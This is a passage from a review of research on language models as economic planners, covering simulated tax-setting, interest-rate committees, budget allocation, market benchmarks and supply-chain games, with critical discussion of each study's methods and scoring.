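SWF = Σ uᵢ / zᵢ

where uᵢ is worker i's utility and zᵢ the same worker's income before tax. Dividing by income gives low earners more weight: a worker on $20,000 counts five times as much per unit of utility as one on $100,000. Zheng and colleagues weighted their sum of utilities in the same way.

Because the score divides each worker's utility by their income, and workers choose their own incomes, the planner can get credit when a worker becomes worse off. For example, if a worker with a utility of 1,000 and an income of $50,000 works less and ends up with a utility of 900 and an income of $40,000, that worker's contribution to the score rises from 0.020 to 0.0225.

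### Did the planner beat the formula?

In the main test in the *LLM Economist*, which used the seven US tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare 93% above its level under the actual US schedule, while a Saez-style alternative raised it by 114%. The planner flattened the four lowest brackets and cut the top rate by five percentage points, while the alternative collected more from incomes between $192,000 and $244,000. The Saez taxes also produced higher welfare in a simpler test with three brackets. Neither of these direct comparisons supports the abstract's claim that the planner's results "improve aggregate social welfare relative to Saez solutions".

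The researchers built the benchmark from the planner's own answer, so the results do not show that theory beats the language model either. For seven brackets, they could not estimate a single elasticity, so they tried variations on the planner's schedule and kept the one with the highest welfare. This search was very unlikely to end up below the planner's score, but its higher score does show that there was a better schedule close to the planner's. For three brackets, they used the formula with elasticities estimated by making small changes to the planner's solution.

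The researchers argue that Saez's method needs such a starting point in their economy. Zheng and colleagues avoided this in their own economy by running the formula with many different elasticities and keeping the value that worked best. A benchmark of that kind would show whether the language model or the formula had found better taxes. A random search with the same number of attempts would too, and it might also show whether the job needs a language model.

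The 93% gain over the US schedule is also hard to interpret, because most of it could come from the language model's judgments about whether workers are satisfied. In the seven-bracket test, the model judges whether each worker's persona would be satisfied with the taxes. A dissatisfied worker loses a fixed amount of utility, which the researchers set so that a rate one bracket out of line cuts utility in half. If every worker disliked the US taxes and accepted the new ones, removing the penalty would double welfare even if no one earned more. For one worker whose utility the researchers plot, the penalty was about 30,000 units in the first tax year and almost zero in the last.

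Using the same model for the planner and the workers adds to the doubt. The planner may do well partly because the simulated workers reason like it, which real taxpayers would not. Testing the finished tax schedule on workers played by a different model, or by people, would help settle this.

The experiments on the design itself are more informative. The researchers varied the length of the tax year and measured welfare as a share of the best attainable. The number of tax schedules the planner could try is roughly the total number of steps divided by the number of steps in a tax year.

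| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Schedules tried (approx.) | Share of best welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 31 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 23 | 90.0% |

The planner did better with longer tax years, up to 128 steps, which is about how long workers took to finish adjusting their hours. With shorter years, it evaluated each tax before workers had fully responded, a mistake real governments can also make. Extra attempts can't explain the improvement, because the planner with the longest years had the fewest attempts.

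The instructions in the prompt mattered about as much. When the prompt told the planner both to experiment and to stick with what worked, it reached 84.9% of the best welfare. It reached 77.9% without the instruction to experiment and 63.0% without the instruction to stick with what worked. Llama 3.1 8B evidently did not balance the two on its own.

Other models did better. Llama reached 90.0% of the maximum, GPT-3.5 Turbo 97.84% and GPT-4o 98.20%. The researchers describe this as swapping the model used in the simulation, so some of the improvement may have come from better simulated workers. All three models are now old, and GPT-3.5 Turbo already came so close to the maximum that a harder economy would be needed to measure how much newer models have improved.

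### Letting the workers vote

In another version, the workers elect a planner every tax year. Candidates publish their reasoning and a proposed tax schedule. One candidate planned to lower the middle rates to win over company founders, and expected teachers not to object to a modest increase in the top rate.

The *LLM Economist* describes two runs in which workers elected the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and held their utilities at around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. Among 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped when the winner had a good tax schedule and drifted when the winner had a poor one. The researchers write that elections can outperform the best fixed tax when people's preferences differ. That is plausible, because a new planner brings new ideas to a search that may have got stuck. But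 two runs cannot show how often this happens, and the smaller one illustrates the risk that a majority will vote for taxes that serve only itself.

### Good policies in fewer attempts

A language model's clearest advantage over a planner trained by reinforcement learning is that it needs far less practice. Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Large Legislative Models* with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two inexpensive models of the time. They described a game to the model, listed the policies it had tried and their results, and asked for the next one. The players were reinforcement-learning agents, not copies of the planner, and they adapted to each new policy.

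In the game Harvest, seven players pick apples, which grow back only if enough apples remain nearby. The planner taxes heavy picking. In Clean Up, the apples stop growing unless players leave the orchard to clean a river, and the planner sets rewards for picking, cleaning and all other actions. In the Escape Room, two of the five players have to hold a lever so that the others can leave through a door. Without a planner, the players in all three games do badly as a group.

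The baselines included the AI Economist's method and two "bandit" algorithms, ε-greedy and UCB, which try options from a fixed menu and increasingly choose those that earned high rewards. The table lists how many evaluation steps each planner took to settle on a policy, followed by the players' total reward.

| Planner | Harvest | Clean Up | Escape Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36,000 steps; 46.4 | 90,000 steps; 35.6 | 32 steps; 25.3 |
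| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51,000 steps; 44.4 | 89,000 steps; 39.2 | 34 steps; 24.4 |
| AI Economist | 984,000 steps; 44.7 | 2,465,000 steps; 43.9 | 5,050 steps; 23.5 |
| ε-greedy | 587,000 steps; 44.0 | 2,003,000 steps; 38.2 | 4,840 steps; 24.0 |
| UCB | 1,574,000 steps; 47.5 | did not settle; 25.9 | 4,301 steps; 26.4 |

The language models settled at least ten times faster in every game. These counts exclude the time players spent adapting to each policy, but Gasztowtt and colleagues report the same pattern with that time included. The models' final results were similar to those of the other methods in Harvest and the Escape Room but clearly worse than the AI Economist's in Clean Up. The best policy in Clean Up pays players generously for cleaning, which produces no apples directly. The AI Economist raised that payment to about 2.75, while Gemini usually stopped near 2.0. Gemini tended to avoid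 extremes, and both models tended to make small changes to earlier policies when a large change would have worked better.

Much of the models' speed came from their prior knowledge. When the researchers removed the description of the game and asked only for numbers that would maximize an unnamed function, both models did significantly worse in every game. A model that has read about overfishing and pollution can make a sensible first guess in a game about apples. The same knowledge could mislead it in an economy that works differently from the ones it has read about.

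When Gasztowtt and colleagues replaced everything the AI Economist's planner could observe about the grid economy with a constant, its performance did not change. A fixed tax schedule was evidently enough in that economy, so the original planner's success is not evidence that it adjusted taxes skilfully as conditions changed.

### A disagreement about what taxes do

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) claim in *TaxAgent* that a language model can set taxes well in a simulated economy. A September 2024 version of Qwen-turbo set taxes over 120 months for 50 simulated households, which were also language-model agents. The score was equality times productivity, with productivity measured as average wealth. For the first 40 months, the model scored about as well as the US tax schedule and the Saez taxes, and after that it scored higher than both. The economy without taxes scored lowest throughout.

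Wang and colleagues credit the model's flexibility in letting inequality rise when productivity fell sharply and reducing it again when production was stable. However, the Saez taxes produced the lowest inflation, while inflation was about 8% under the model's policies.

Without taxes, the economy in TaxAgent had low productivity and unemployment above 10%. In the AI Economist's grid world, the same policy always gave the highest productivity and the lowest equality. The grid world thus has a trade-off between equality and output, while redistribution improves both in TaxAgent. A planner that favors redistribution will therefore seem to perform well in TaxAgent and to sacrifice output in the grid world, whatever its skill. Neither simulation can show which result is closer to the truth, because the outcome depends on how its builders linked taxes, spending and work.

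One remedy is to fit the simulation to real data. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, November 2026) does this with simulated households that learned from US spending surveys from 2014 to 2018, and it uses national statistics to set up the wider economy. Its one-year forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8% of actual output, consumption and productive capital. A language model then tried out candidate tax policies in the simulator before choosing one. Simulated GDP in 2025 was 8.89% higher than when the model chose without testing them. In a scenario where an epidemic hit the economy, the same comparison showed a 10.29% gain.

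The improvement seems real within the simulation, and it makes sense that a planner does better when it can test a policy first. But the experiment compares two ways of using a language model, so it does not show that either would beat an economist or a simple rule. A gap of almost 10% of GDP between two tax policies would be extraordinary in a real economy, so either the model's direct choices were poor or the simulated economy is unusually sensitive to taxes.

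The sensitivity is a real worry because a tax planner most needs to know how many hours people will work after a tax change, and the simulation can barely predict that for individuals. Mi and colleagues measured how well it predicts changes in individual behaviour, on a scale where an error of 1 is no better than assuming the average change for everyone. The errors were 0.88 for spending and 0.94 for hours worked. The simulation also had far too few people without jobs, with about 7% working no hours, against 24.1% in the survey data.

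### Simulated interest-rate committees

Interest rates are the other policy that researchers have let language models set, though less often than the name "simulated economy" suggests. In many of these simulations, the models play only households or firms. *Shachi* (2025) describes one of the best known, EconAgent, in which fixed rules collect taxes and adjust the interest rate for 100 language-model households. In *SimCity* (2025), the central bank follows a version of the Taylor rule, a formula that raises the rate when inflation is above its target or output is above its trend. Because rules set the policy in these economies, realistic results from them are not evidence of how well a language model would set it.

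Studies that have language models choose the interest rate usually aim to predict the US Federal Reserve's decisions. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) had language models play the members of the Fed's rate-setting committee, the FOMC, in a five-stage meeting. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) built a similar committee and reported 93.75% accuracy on meetings in 2023 and 2024, better than MiniFed and a standard statistical method. The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so that figure corresponds to 15 right out of 16, and one more mistake would have lowered it to 87.5%.

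The July 2026 version of *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulates all 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026, with GPT-4o playing every member. An earlier version (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025) simulated the July 2025 meeting and arrived at a federal funds rate of 4.42%, inside the actual target range of 4.25% to 4.50%.

Before each simulated meeting, GPT-4o receives the economic data available at the time, the Fed's previous statement and a member's biography, and gives the rate that member would prefer. The members then discuss the economy in one round and the interest rate in another. The chair proposes a rate and everyone votes. If a majority objects, the median of the members' preferred rates becomes the decision. Each meeting starts from the rate the Fed actually set at the previous one, so errors cannot accumulate.

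The Fed left the rate unchanged at 144 of the 218 meetings, so "no change" is a strong forecast. The table therefore also shows errors for just the 74 meetings where the Fed changed the rate. Errors are in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Method | Average error, all meetings | Average error, Fed moved | Right direction, Fed moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee with discussion | 8.3 | 12.8 | 91.9% |
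| Same opinions, mechanical vote | 7.5 | 13.6 | 90.5% |
| No change | 12.6 | 37.0 | 0% |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 35.0 | 66.2% |

The committee clearly beats a forecast of no change, especially when the Fed changed rates. The Taylor rule is easier to beat than it looks, because the Fed usually changes rates gradually. A rule that starts from the last rate and moves part of the way toward its target, like the one in SimCity, would be a fairer comparison.

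Discussion added almost nothing to forecasting accuracy. A mechanical vote, which combines the same GPT-4o opinions with a formula, did slightly better overall. The forecasting ability therefore lies in the individual opinions. Discussion mainly produced agreement, and dissent rose by about 40% without it.

GPT-4o may have recalled the Fed's decisions from its training data. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked it for the rate changes without supplying any data, it correctly stated 97.2% of them. They argue that the simulation does not draw on this memory, since the average error was 8.2 points for meetings before the model's training data ended in October 2023 and 9.1 points for the 22 meetings after. Nine of the ten largest errors also came at meetings whose rate changes GPT-4o had recalled correctly. In March 2020, for example, the Fed made an emergency cut to 0.125%, while the simulated committee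 cut only to 0.78%.

This is good evidence against simple copying, but the committee got the direction of 78.3% of decisions right in the most recent period, 2023 to 2026, compared with 90.8% over the whole sample. Memory may have helped with the earlier meetings, though the recent period has only 23 meetings, and the score was about as low for 2015 to 2019, which the training data covers.

Kazinnik and Sinclair also used the simulated committee for experiments that nobody could run on the real one. In one, a president demands a rate one percentage point lower. When only the chair gave in, the other members outvoted the chair and the decision hardly changed. When the president made the demand in public, the committee moved about 10 basis points towards it, although the demand contained no economic information. A public demand for a higher rate moved the committee about as far the other way.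 A language model that sets policy might therefore yield somewhat to public pressure, and no voting rule would prevent this, because the pressure shifted the members' own preferences.

The committee's membership mattered far more. GPT-4o played every member in a scenario with rising unemployment and stubborn inflation. With the actual members of mid-2026, the committee ended the year with an interest rate of 2.96%. With four of the twelve replaced by past officials known for fighting inflation, the rate was 4.06%, and with four replaced by officials known for worrying about jobs, it was 2.38%. The model and the data were the same each time, so the biographies in the prompts account for the difference of 1.68 percentage points between the last two rates.

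### Judging the rate by its results

Predicting the Fed's decisions is a different skill from setting good interest rates. Scoring a committee on how closely it matches the Fed rewards it for repeating the Fed's mistakes and penalizes it for making better decisions. To measure planning, a simulation has to model how each decision affects inflation and output.

In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (October 2026) designed a test in which Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small language model, sets policy in six standard macroeconomic models. At each turn it chooses a policy, such as a change in the interest rate, and loses more points the further inflation, output and similar measures end up from their targets. They plan to compare its performance with doing nothing, choosing at random and following a simple rule. The main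 results tables still contain "TBD" in place of numbers, so the test provides no evidence yet of how well the language model sets policy.

A preliminary check without the language model revealed a problem with the scoring. Dubey and colleagues chose some policies by hand and scored them over a short period. In a recession, a small interest-rate cut raised the penalty from 216 to 219, and a cut ten times as large raised it to 248. Most central banks would cut rates in a recession, but the benefits can take several quarters to arrive, and the score also counts what happens before then. A planner trained on such a score could learn that doing nothing is safest.

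## Can language models allocate resources directly, and do they do better than a market?

Direct allocation, such as choosing which projects get money or which factory gets steel, is closer to central planning in the strict sense than setting taxes or interest rates. Researchers have tested language models on small versions of this task, and a few have compared a planner with a market.

### Choosing projects within a budget

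Suppose a city has a budget of 10 and three possible projects. Project A costs 6 and is worth 9 to residents, while B and C cost 5 each and are worth 7 each. A has the highest ratio of value to cost, at 1.5 against 1.4 for the others, so a planner that always picks the project with the highest ratio starts with A. That leaves 4, which is too little for B or C, so the plan is worth 9. Choosing B and C instead uses the whole budget and is worth 14.

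Three projects allow only eight combinations, so anyone can check them all. Each additional project doubles the number, so 20 projects allow more than a million. A computer program can still search that many quickly, but a language model working through them in text cannot.

Damle and Faltings gave their three models, all from 2024, problems of this kind with residents' votes as the measure of value. One prompt told the model to follow the best-value-first rule exactly. Another told it to treat the task as an optimization problem but suggested much the same steps. A "hill climb" prompt told the model to draft five small sets of projects with different aims, such as low cost or variety, and then build its final list from those projects. Every prompt included two solved examples.

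The score is the value of the model's list divided by the value of the list produced by the best-value-first rule. Damle and Faltings call that rule a "utility-maximizing oracle", but it can miss the best plan. In the example above it would choose A, so a model that also chose A would score 100% with a plan worth 9 out of a possible 14. However, there is always a further project that would raise the value of the rule's list to at least the best possible value, if the budget allowed it. In the example, adding B gives 16. The average scores with the votes supplied as numbers were as follows.

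| Model | Best value first | Optimization | Hill climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 65% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, NVIDIA version | 55% | 51% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 59% | 90% | 88% |

On average, no model matched a rule that takes a few lines of code, and the models did badly even when the prompt spelled out the rule. In one case Llama stopped after spending $137,000 of a $500,000 budget, with the explanation that the next project was too expensive. Applying the rule used $481,400. In another case Llama listed five projects costing $815,825, then wrote an explanation that identified the overspend and cut the list to three. The answer still contained all five because the list came before the explanation. With numerical votes, about a fifth of the answers were unusable because they broke the budget or the required format.

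These failures are probably weak evidence about current models, which can write and run a short program to find the best list. The tests with other kinds of input are more relevant to the knowledge problem. In one, Damle and Faltings had GPT-4o rewrite the votes as ordinary sentences. In another, they removed the votes and left only each voter's age, sex and education. Average scores were 67% with numerical votes, 70% with sentences and 68% with no votes.

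Damle and Faltings take this as a sign that models can plan from unstructured text. The difference is small, though, and the best combination of model and prompt did better with numbers (90%) than with sentences (79%). The score without votes is harder to interpret, because the models may have guessed well what residents wanted or made poor use of the votes in the other tests. Scoring random lists that spend the whole budget would help distinguish these explanations. The sentences were also unusually informative, because GPT-4o wrote them from complete ballots, while real residents leave things out.

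Scores rose when the researchers banned some projects from being funded together. With the best-value-first prompt, Qwen's score rose from 59% to 87%. But the rule Qwen was compared with loses its guarantee under such bans, so the higher score does not show that Qwen planned better.

A city can avoid most of these errors by having the model write the allocation rule and ordinary software do the arithmetic, as Thach and colleagues did. They searched for rules that serve both total utility and fairness. These aims provably conflict, so someone still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

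None of this compares a planner with a market. Participatory budgeting mostly concerns things like parks and street lighting, which residents share and markets tend to undersupply. Some form of planning is normal for these goods, and the realistic alternative to a language model is counting votes and applying a simple rule.

General ability is also a poor guide to how a model will allocate resources. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), a model assigns jobs one at a time to members of a community, knowing how many jobs each has had and how well they performed. Claude 4.1 Opus and GPT-5 High, then first and second in a general ranking of chatbots, came 13th and 20th on this test. Many models favoured efficiency over fairness, so some may have ranked low partly because they weighed the two differently from the scoring formula. The models also changed their allocations under social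 persuasion, which is a serious weakness in a planner because anyone who wants resources has a reason to try to persuade it.

### Buying, scheduling and pricing without the facts

The budget tests give the model all the costs. In *EconEvals* (2025), a model has to buy supplies, assign workers to tasks or set prices in an unfamiliar environment, and it has to learn how that environment works by trial and error.

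The main tests evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o at three levels of difficulty. All three showed substantial but varying competence at the basic level. At the medium and hard levels, none came close to the maximum score, and some scored near the minimum. Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly did best in procurement and scheduling.

In *Market-Bench*, Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models on a similar mix of buying and pricing. Twenty models competed as shopkeepers, each starting with 22,500 in cash. In each of six rounds they bid for stock in an auction, set retail prices and wrote a slogan that helped determine which buyers saw their offers. The models had to infer from past sales what kinds of buyers they faced.

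Over ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned an average profit of 36,589, almost five times GPT-4o's 7,619. Together, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash earned just over half of all the profit. Newer models did not always earn more. DeepSeek V3.2 earned 616, less than a tenth of what the small model Phi-4 earned. One version of Qwen3 earned nothing because it never submitted a valid bid.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores understate what current models can do. Profit in Market-Bench is also a relative measure, because each model's earnings depend on the mistakes of the other 19. Winning shows that a model is good at getting resources for itself, but a planner needs to know who should have them. In Market-Bench, inequality among the sellers rose while fewer of them remained active.

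### A planning model against a bidding market

Rohit Krishnan ran a direct comparison in which all the participants were language models dividing up work. He described it in the 2026 blog post *Why Coase needs Hayek*. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because using a market has its own costs.

Krishnan wrote 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis (drawing material together into a balanced answer). A strong model did each task alone as a baseline. In the planned version, a leading model split the task into parts, sent them to three workers, criticized what came back and revised it. In the market version, three models bid for the whole task, the winner attempted it and a judge assessed the answer. If the answer was bad, another model could try. Each model's reputation carried over to later tasks.

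The table gives scores out of 10. The column for the other ten tasks follows from the published averages if every task counts equally.

| Arrangement | All 15 tasks | Reasoning | Other ten tasks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 7.2 | 5.1 | about 8.3 | $1.69 |
| Planner with workers | 6.7 | 5.2 | about 7.5 | $5.33 |
| Market | 7.2 | 7.1 | about 7.3 | $1.34 |

The market cost a quarter as much as the planner and scored higher overall. Its lead came entirely from the five reasoning tasks. One probability problem accounted for much of that lead, because only the market runs produced the right answer. On the other ten tasks, the market did slightly worse than the planner and clearly worse than one model alone. In coding, four of the 15 market runs ended without any model taking the job. Krishnan acknowledges that the sample is small, and with only five reasoning tasks,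 a single problem can change the ranking.

The planner and the bidders had almost the same information, since any of them could read the text of the tasks. A bidder might have had better information about its own ability, but Krishnan's earlier work found that models are very bad at judging that. So the bids carried little information, and this was hardly a market in Hayek's sense, where prices combine what different people know. The market won because a second model could try after the first had failed. A planner could do the same by sending the whole problem to several models and keeping the best answer, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of retries than for the value of prices.

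It is even weaker evidence about dividing goods among people. A failed attempt at a task costs a few cents and leaves the task available for somebody else, but if a planner gives the last hospital scanner to the wrong town, patients elsewhere wait. Krishnan's judge could also score each answer, whereas no judge can look up how much a family values a larger flat. And the models had no needs of their own, so nobody had to find out what they needed or stop them from exaggerating it.

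### A planning algorithm against a simulated market

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares how a planner and two markets divide goods. ("Polycentric" means having many centres of decision.) All three are ordinary algorithms, not language models. Each artificial economy has 150 sectors and 140 firms.

The planner receives an estimate of demand with an average error of about 3% and works out how much every sector must produce by solving x = Ax + d, the equation for planning in physical units. It then raises the supply of essential goods towards at least 94% of demand where capacity allows. In the two markets, firms produce more when their expected margins are high, and prices rise or fall with excess demand over ten rounds. One of these markets, the "meta-market", has smoother prices and more backup supply.

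A separate program scores the results on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, pollution and rights violations. The planner's average loss was 0.10 in the main set of ten economies, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for the meta-market. The planner also did better than both markets in five further economies and under every set of weights tested. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left 8% of essential demand unmet, compared with 78% for the ordinary market and 67% for the meta-market.

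Fernández Salguero explains at length why these numbers do not show that planning is better. The largest problem is that many sectors have no firms. The program places each of the 140 firms in a random sector, which should leave about 59 of the 150 sectors empty (150 × (149/150)¹⁴⁰ ≈ 59). In the economy that Fernández Salguero checked, 61 were empty. New firms can't enter these sectors, however high the price goes, while the planner can order production in every sector.

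A market that new firms can't enter lacks one of the main ways real markets end shortages. Instead, the program gives empty sectors some free supply, equal to 10% of demand in the ordinary market and 22% in the meta-market, plus an informal sector. The meta-market's 11-percentage-point advantage in the fuel crisis is close to that 12-point difference, so it may come more from free goods than from better trading.

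Other choices favour the planner too. The program sets the planner's rights violations to zero, so no test could have found one. The planner's rule protecting essential goods matches one of the main items in the score, and the markets have no equivalent, such as a strategic reserve. The score also counts the planner's total output as if households could receive all of it. In the earlier example with steel and electricity, it would count all 100 units of electricity as going to households, although they could use only 95.

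The planner and the markets also had different information. The program told the planner the whole table of inputs, every sector's capacity and which goods were essential, and gave it an estimate based on the average of hidden local information. This is most of what Hayek said a planner could not collect. Firms never used the table and did not have to buy the inputs it listed.

A test of dishonest reporting has the same weakness. The program caught 91% of exaggerated claims by comparing each claim with an audit signal close to the person's true need, but a planner with such a signal would have little need to ask people what they need.

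Fernández Salguero proposes a fairer version in which firms buy inputs through the same network that constrains the planner, both sides pay for new capacity and wait for it, and each participant starts with only the facts it could plausibly know. A language model could then play the planner, the firms or both. The current benchmark provides no evidence about whether a language model would plan well.

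### Supply chains run by language models

Language models can also make decisions for separate firms or people, without a central planner. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that models bargaining on behalf of their users may not reach a stable or efficient allocation. Human societies have the same problem and often use a designed procedure instead, as when a city assigns pupils to schools using families' ranked lists. A central program makes that allocation, but it relies on the preferences participants report.

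*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a supply chain with no such procedure. It uses the Beer Distribution Game, a classic management exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each order stock from the next firm up the chain. Every firm pays for unsold stock and for orders it cannot fill. Customer demand varies randomly between 0 and 8 units per period, and the models were told this.

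Human players tend to turn small changes in demand into large swings in orders, which get bigger at each step up the chain. Managers call this the bullwhip effect, and the models produced it too. Jiang and colleagues tested teams of simpler models (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1) and teams of stronger reasoners (DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5), and the variance of orders grew by 74% to 82% in both kinds of team.

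One cause was that the models consistently gave too little weight to goods they had ordered but not yet received. Suppose a wholesaler is 4 units short and orders 4, which take a few periods to arrive. If it looks only at its shelves in the next period, it sees the same shortage and orders another 4. Once all 8 units arrive, it stops ordering, so the distributor that supplies it sees orders surge and then collapse.

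Replacing a simple model further up the chain with a stronger one lowered that firm's costs but raised the total for all four firms. Jiang and colleagues describe this as self-interest, although each player's goal in the game was to minimize its own costs. A model told to minimize the total might place different orders.

Sharing information helped more reliably than adding one stronger model. When each model received data on the other firms' stock and unfilled orders, the average variance of orders fell from 39 to 20 in the DeepSeek-V3 teams and from 31 to 14 in the GPT-5 teams. Total costs were lowest when all four firms used a stronger model and shared this data.

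This game has no central planner, so it cannot show that one would do better. It isn't a full market either, because the firms choose only quantities and no price signals scarcity. A comparison with a planner could easily mislead, because the planner would naturally see all four firms' stocks. If it beat firms that each saw only their own, the extra information might be the reason, since the firms themselves improved when they received it.

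Jiang and colleagues also tried a simple formula that adjusts orders to recent demand, and it produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect. This counted against the formula because the study was meant to imitate people, but someone running a supply chain would probably prefer it, at least while demand stayed this predictable.

### A market that rewards information

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) tested a much more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, in July 2026. Qian published the predictions and pass marks before running the experiments, which makes it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards.

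In the first experiment, copies of the model bet on an uncertain outcome. All the bets go into a pool, and those who backed the right outcome share it in proportion to how much they bet on it. Suppose two bettors have 100 each and the outcome is a coin toss. One knows the result and puts everything on it, while the other knows nothing and puts 50 on each side. The winning bets total 150 of the 200 in the pool, so the informed bettor receives about 133 and the other about 67. The informed bettor now has twice as much as the other, and each further round doubles the ratio again.

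Qian's prediction generalizes this:

G₁ − G₂ = I₁ − I₂

G is the average logarithmic growth rate of a bettor's wealth, and I is the information in that bettor's stated beliefs. Every bettor faces the same odds, so the odds cancel when one bettor's growth rate is subtracted from another's. The largest error was 0.046, just under the preset limit of 0.05. Qian notes that the equation holds automatically for a bettor who updates beliefs perfectly, so the result mainly shows that Opus 4.8 handles probabilities well in simple puzzles.

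In a 40-round market, one copy saw an accurate clue, another saw a clue that was wrong 10% of the time and a third saw one that was wrong 25% of the time. The copy with the accurate clue ended with at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs, because its lead compounded. If every copy bets according to its beliefs, the best-informed copy's lead over the one whose clue is wrong 10% of the time grows by about 38% per round, to more than 400,000 to one after 40 rounds.

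Luck also affected the results. Two copies with identical clues should have finished equally rich, but they did so in only two of the four runs that Qian could score. The copies often bet everything they had, so one unlucky bet could permanently bankrupt a copy.

Qian did not compare this market with a planner, but another puzzle comes close to doing so. One copy of the model sees a random coin toss, and another sees only whether the answer matches that toss. Each clue is useless alone, so each copy spreads its bets evenly, and the odds in a market between them would reveal nothing. A single copy that saw both clues worked out the answer and captured 90% of the available information. A central decision maker has a real advantage here if somebody brings it both clues, but the knowledge problem concerns that very step.

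The betting market also shows that a system can produce good information without producing a good distribution. It moves money to whoever predicts best, regardless of need. That helps people find out what is true, but few would want to divide food or housing that way.

Qian's second experiment is relevant to planners who steer with taxes and subsidies. Twenty copies of Opus 4.8 chose among 16 positions. Pay was highest at position 12, and a bonus at position 0 represented a regulator's incentive. When the bonus was 18 and the best pay elsewhere was 8.4, all 20 copies chose position 0 in all eight runs. When the bonus was 6, seven runs ended near position 12 and one ended almost exactly at position 0, although the conditions were identical. The copies never stayed spread out between the two positions, so Qian could not test the theory of gradual responses as intended.

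Lange's price board relies on demand changing gradually as prices change. When it raises a price slightly, some buyers drop out and others stay, because they differ in what they want and can afford. If thousands of firms delegated their purchasing to copies of one model with similar instructions, a small price rise might change nothing and a slightly larger one might remove most of the demand. The board could then swing between shortage and glut however carefully it adjusted prices.

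Qian's agents were an extreme case because they all faced the same payments and earned a little extra for choosing the same position as their neighbours. Real firms would give their models different budgets and needs, which should smooth the response.

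## Do language models repeat the views of mainstream economists?

Researchers who test planner agents usually give them the goal and most of the facts. But when an official gives a chatbot neither and just asks whether a tariff will protect jobs, the answer depends on what the model has learned about how economies work. Comparing its opinions with those of economists is one way to find out what it has learned. A panel of leading economists has voted on policy statements since 2011, and its votes are a good record for this comparison.

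### A panel of economists and fifteen models

The panel belongs to the Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets at the University of Chicago. Members respond to a statement with one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or give no opinion. They rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a comment. In the center's *AI, Innovation and Society*, a poll about banning ChatGPT, Veronica Guerrieri of Chicago agreed with a statement at a confidence of 7, while Yuriy Gorodnichenko of Berkeley chose "uncertain" at a confidence of 1. Olivier Blanchard thought that no ban could work and commented that "the premise of the question is wrong". The center publishes the votes by name, along with totals weighted by confidence.

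Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, collected 45,983 responses from 179 of these economists to 885 statements published between November 2011 and January 2026. The most common topics are trade, finance and taxation. Gürdal and Torul put the same statements to 15 models, three each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. The models range from 2024 releases, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, to those current in March 2026. Developers have since replaced even the newest of them.

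The prompt began "You are an expert academic economist". Each model had to choose one of the five answers, justify it in one or two sentences, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. "No opinion" was not an option. Each model answered each statement once, with randomness turned off, and all but two of DeepSeek's models answered without a long chain of reasoning first.

The main score is the share of statements on which a model chose the most common answer among the economists who gave an opinion. A "near match" also counts answers one step away. The table shows seven of the models. For the last column, Gürdal and Torul treated a confidence of 8 out of 10 as 80%.

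| Respondent | Exact match | Near match | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 64.6% | 95.4% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 96.4% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% | 93.0% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2% | 94.0% | 80.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 96.6% | 64.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 51.6% | 85.1% | 72.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 78.0% | 84.1% |
| Individual economists | 52.4% | – | 57.8% |

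The last row shows that members of the panel chose its most common answer only 52.4% of the time, even though their own votes help decide which answer that is. Thirteen of the 15 models chose it more often, so most of the models are closer to the centre of the panel than a typical member is.

The near-match scores are less impressive than they look. "Agree" is one step from both "strongly agree" and "uncertain", and those three answers make up about 82% of the opinions the economists gave. A respondent who answered "agree" every time would therefore get a high near-match score without knowing any economics.

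Newer models did not consistently match the panel more often than older ones. GPT-4o matched it more often than GPT-5.1, which was released more than a year later, and the match rate fell from 59.0% for Grok 4 to 45.2% for Grok 4.1. Grok 4.1 disagreed with 43.7% of the statements and chose "uncertain" for fewer than 1% of them.

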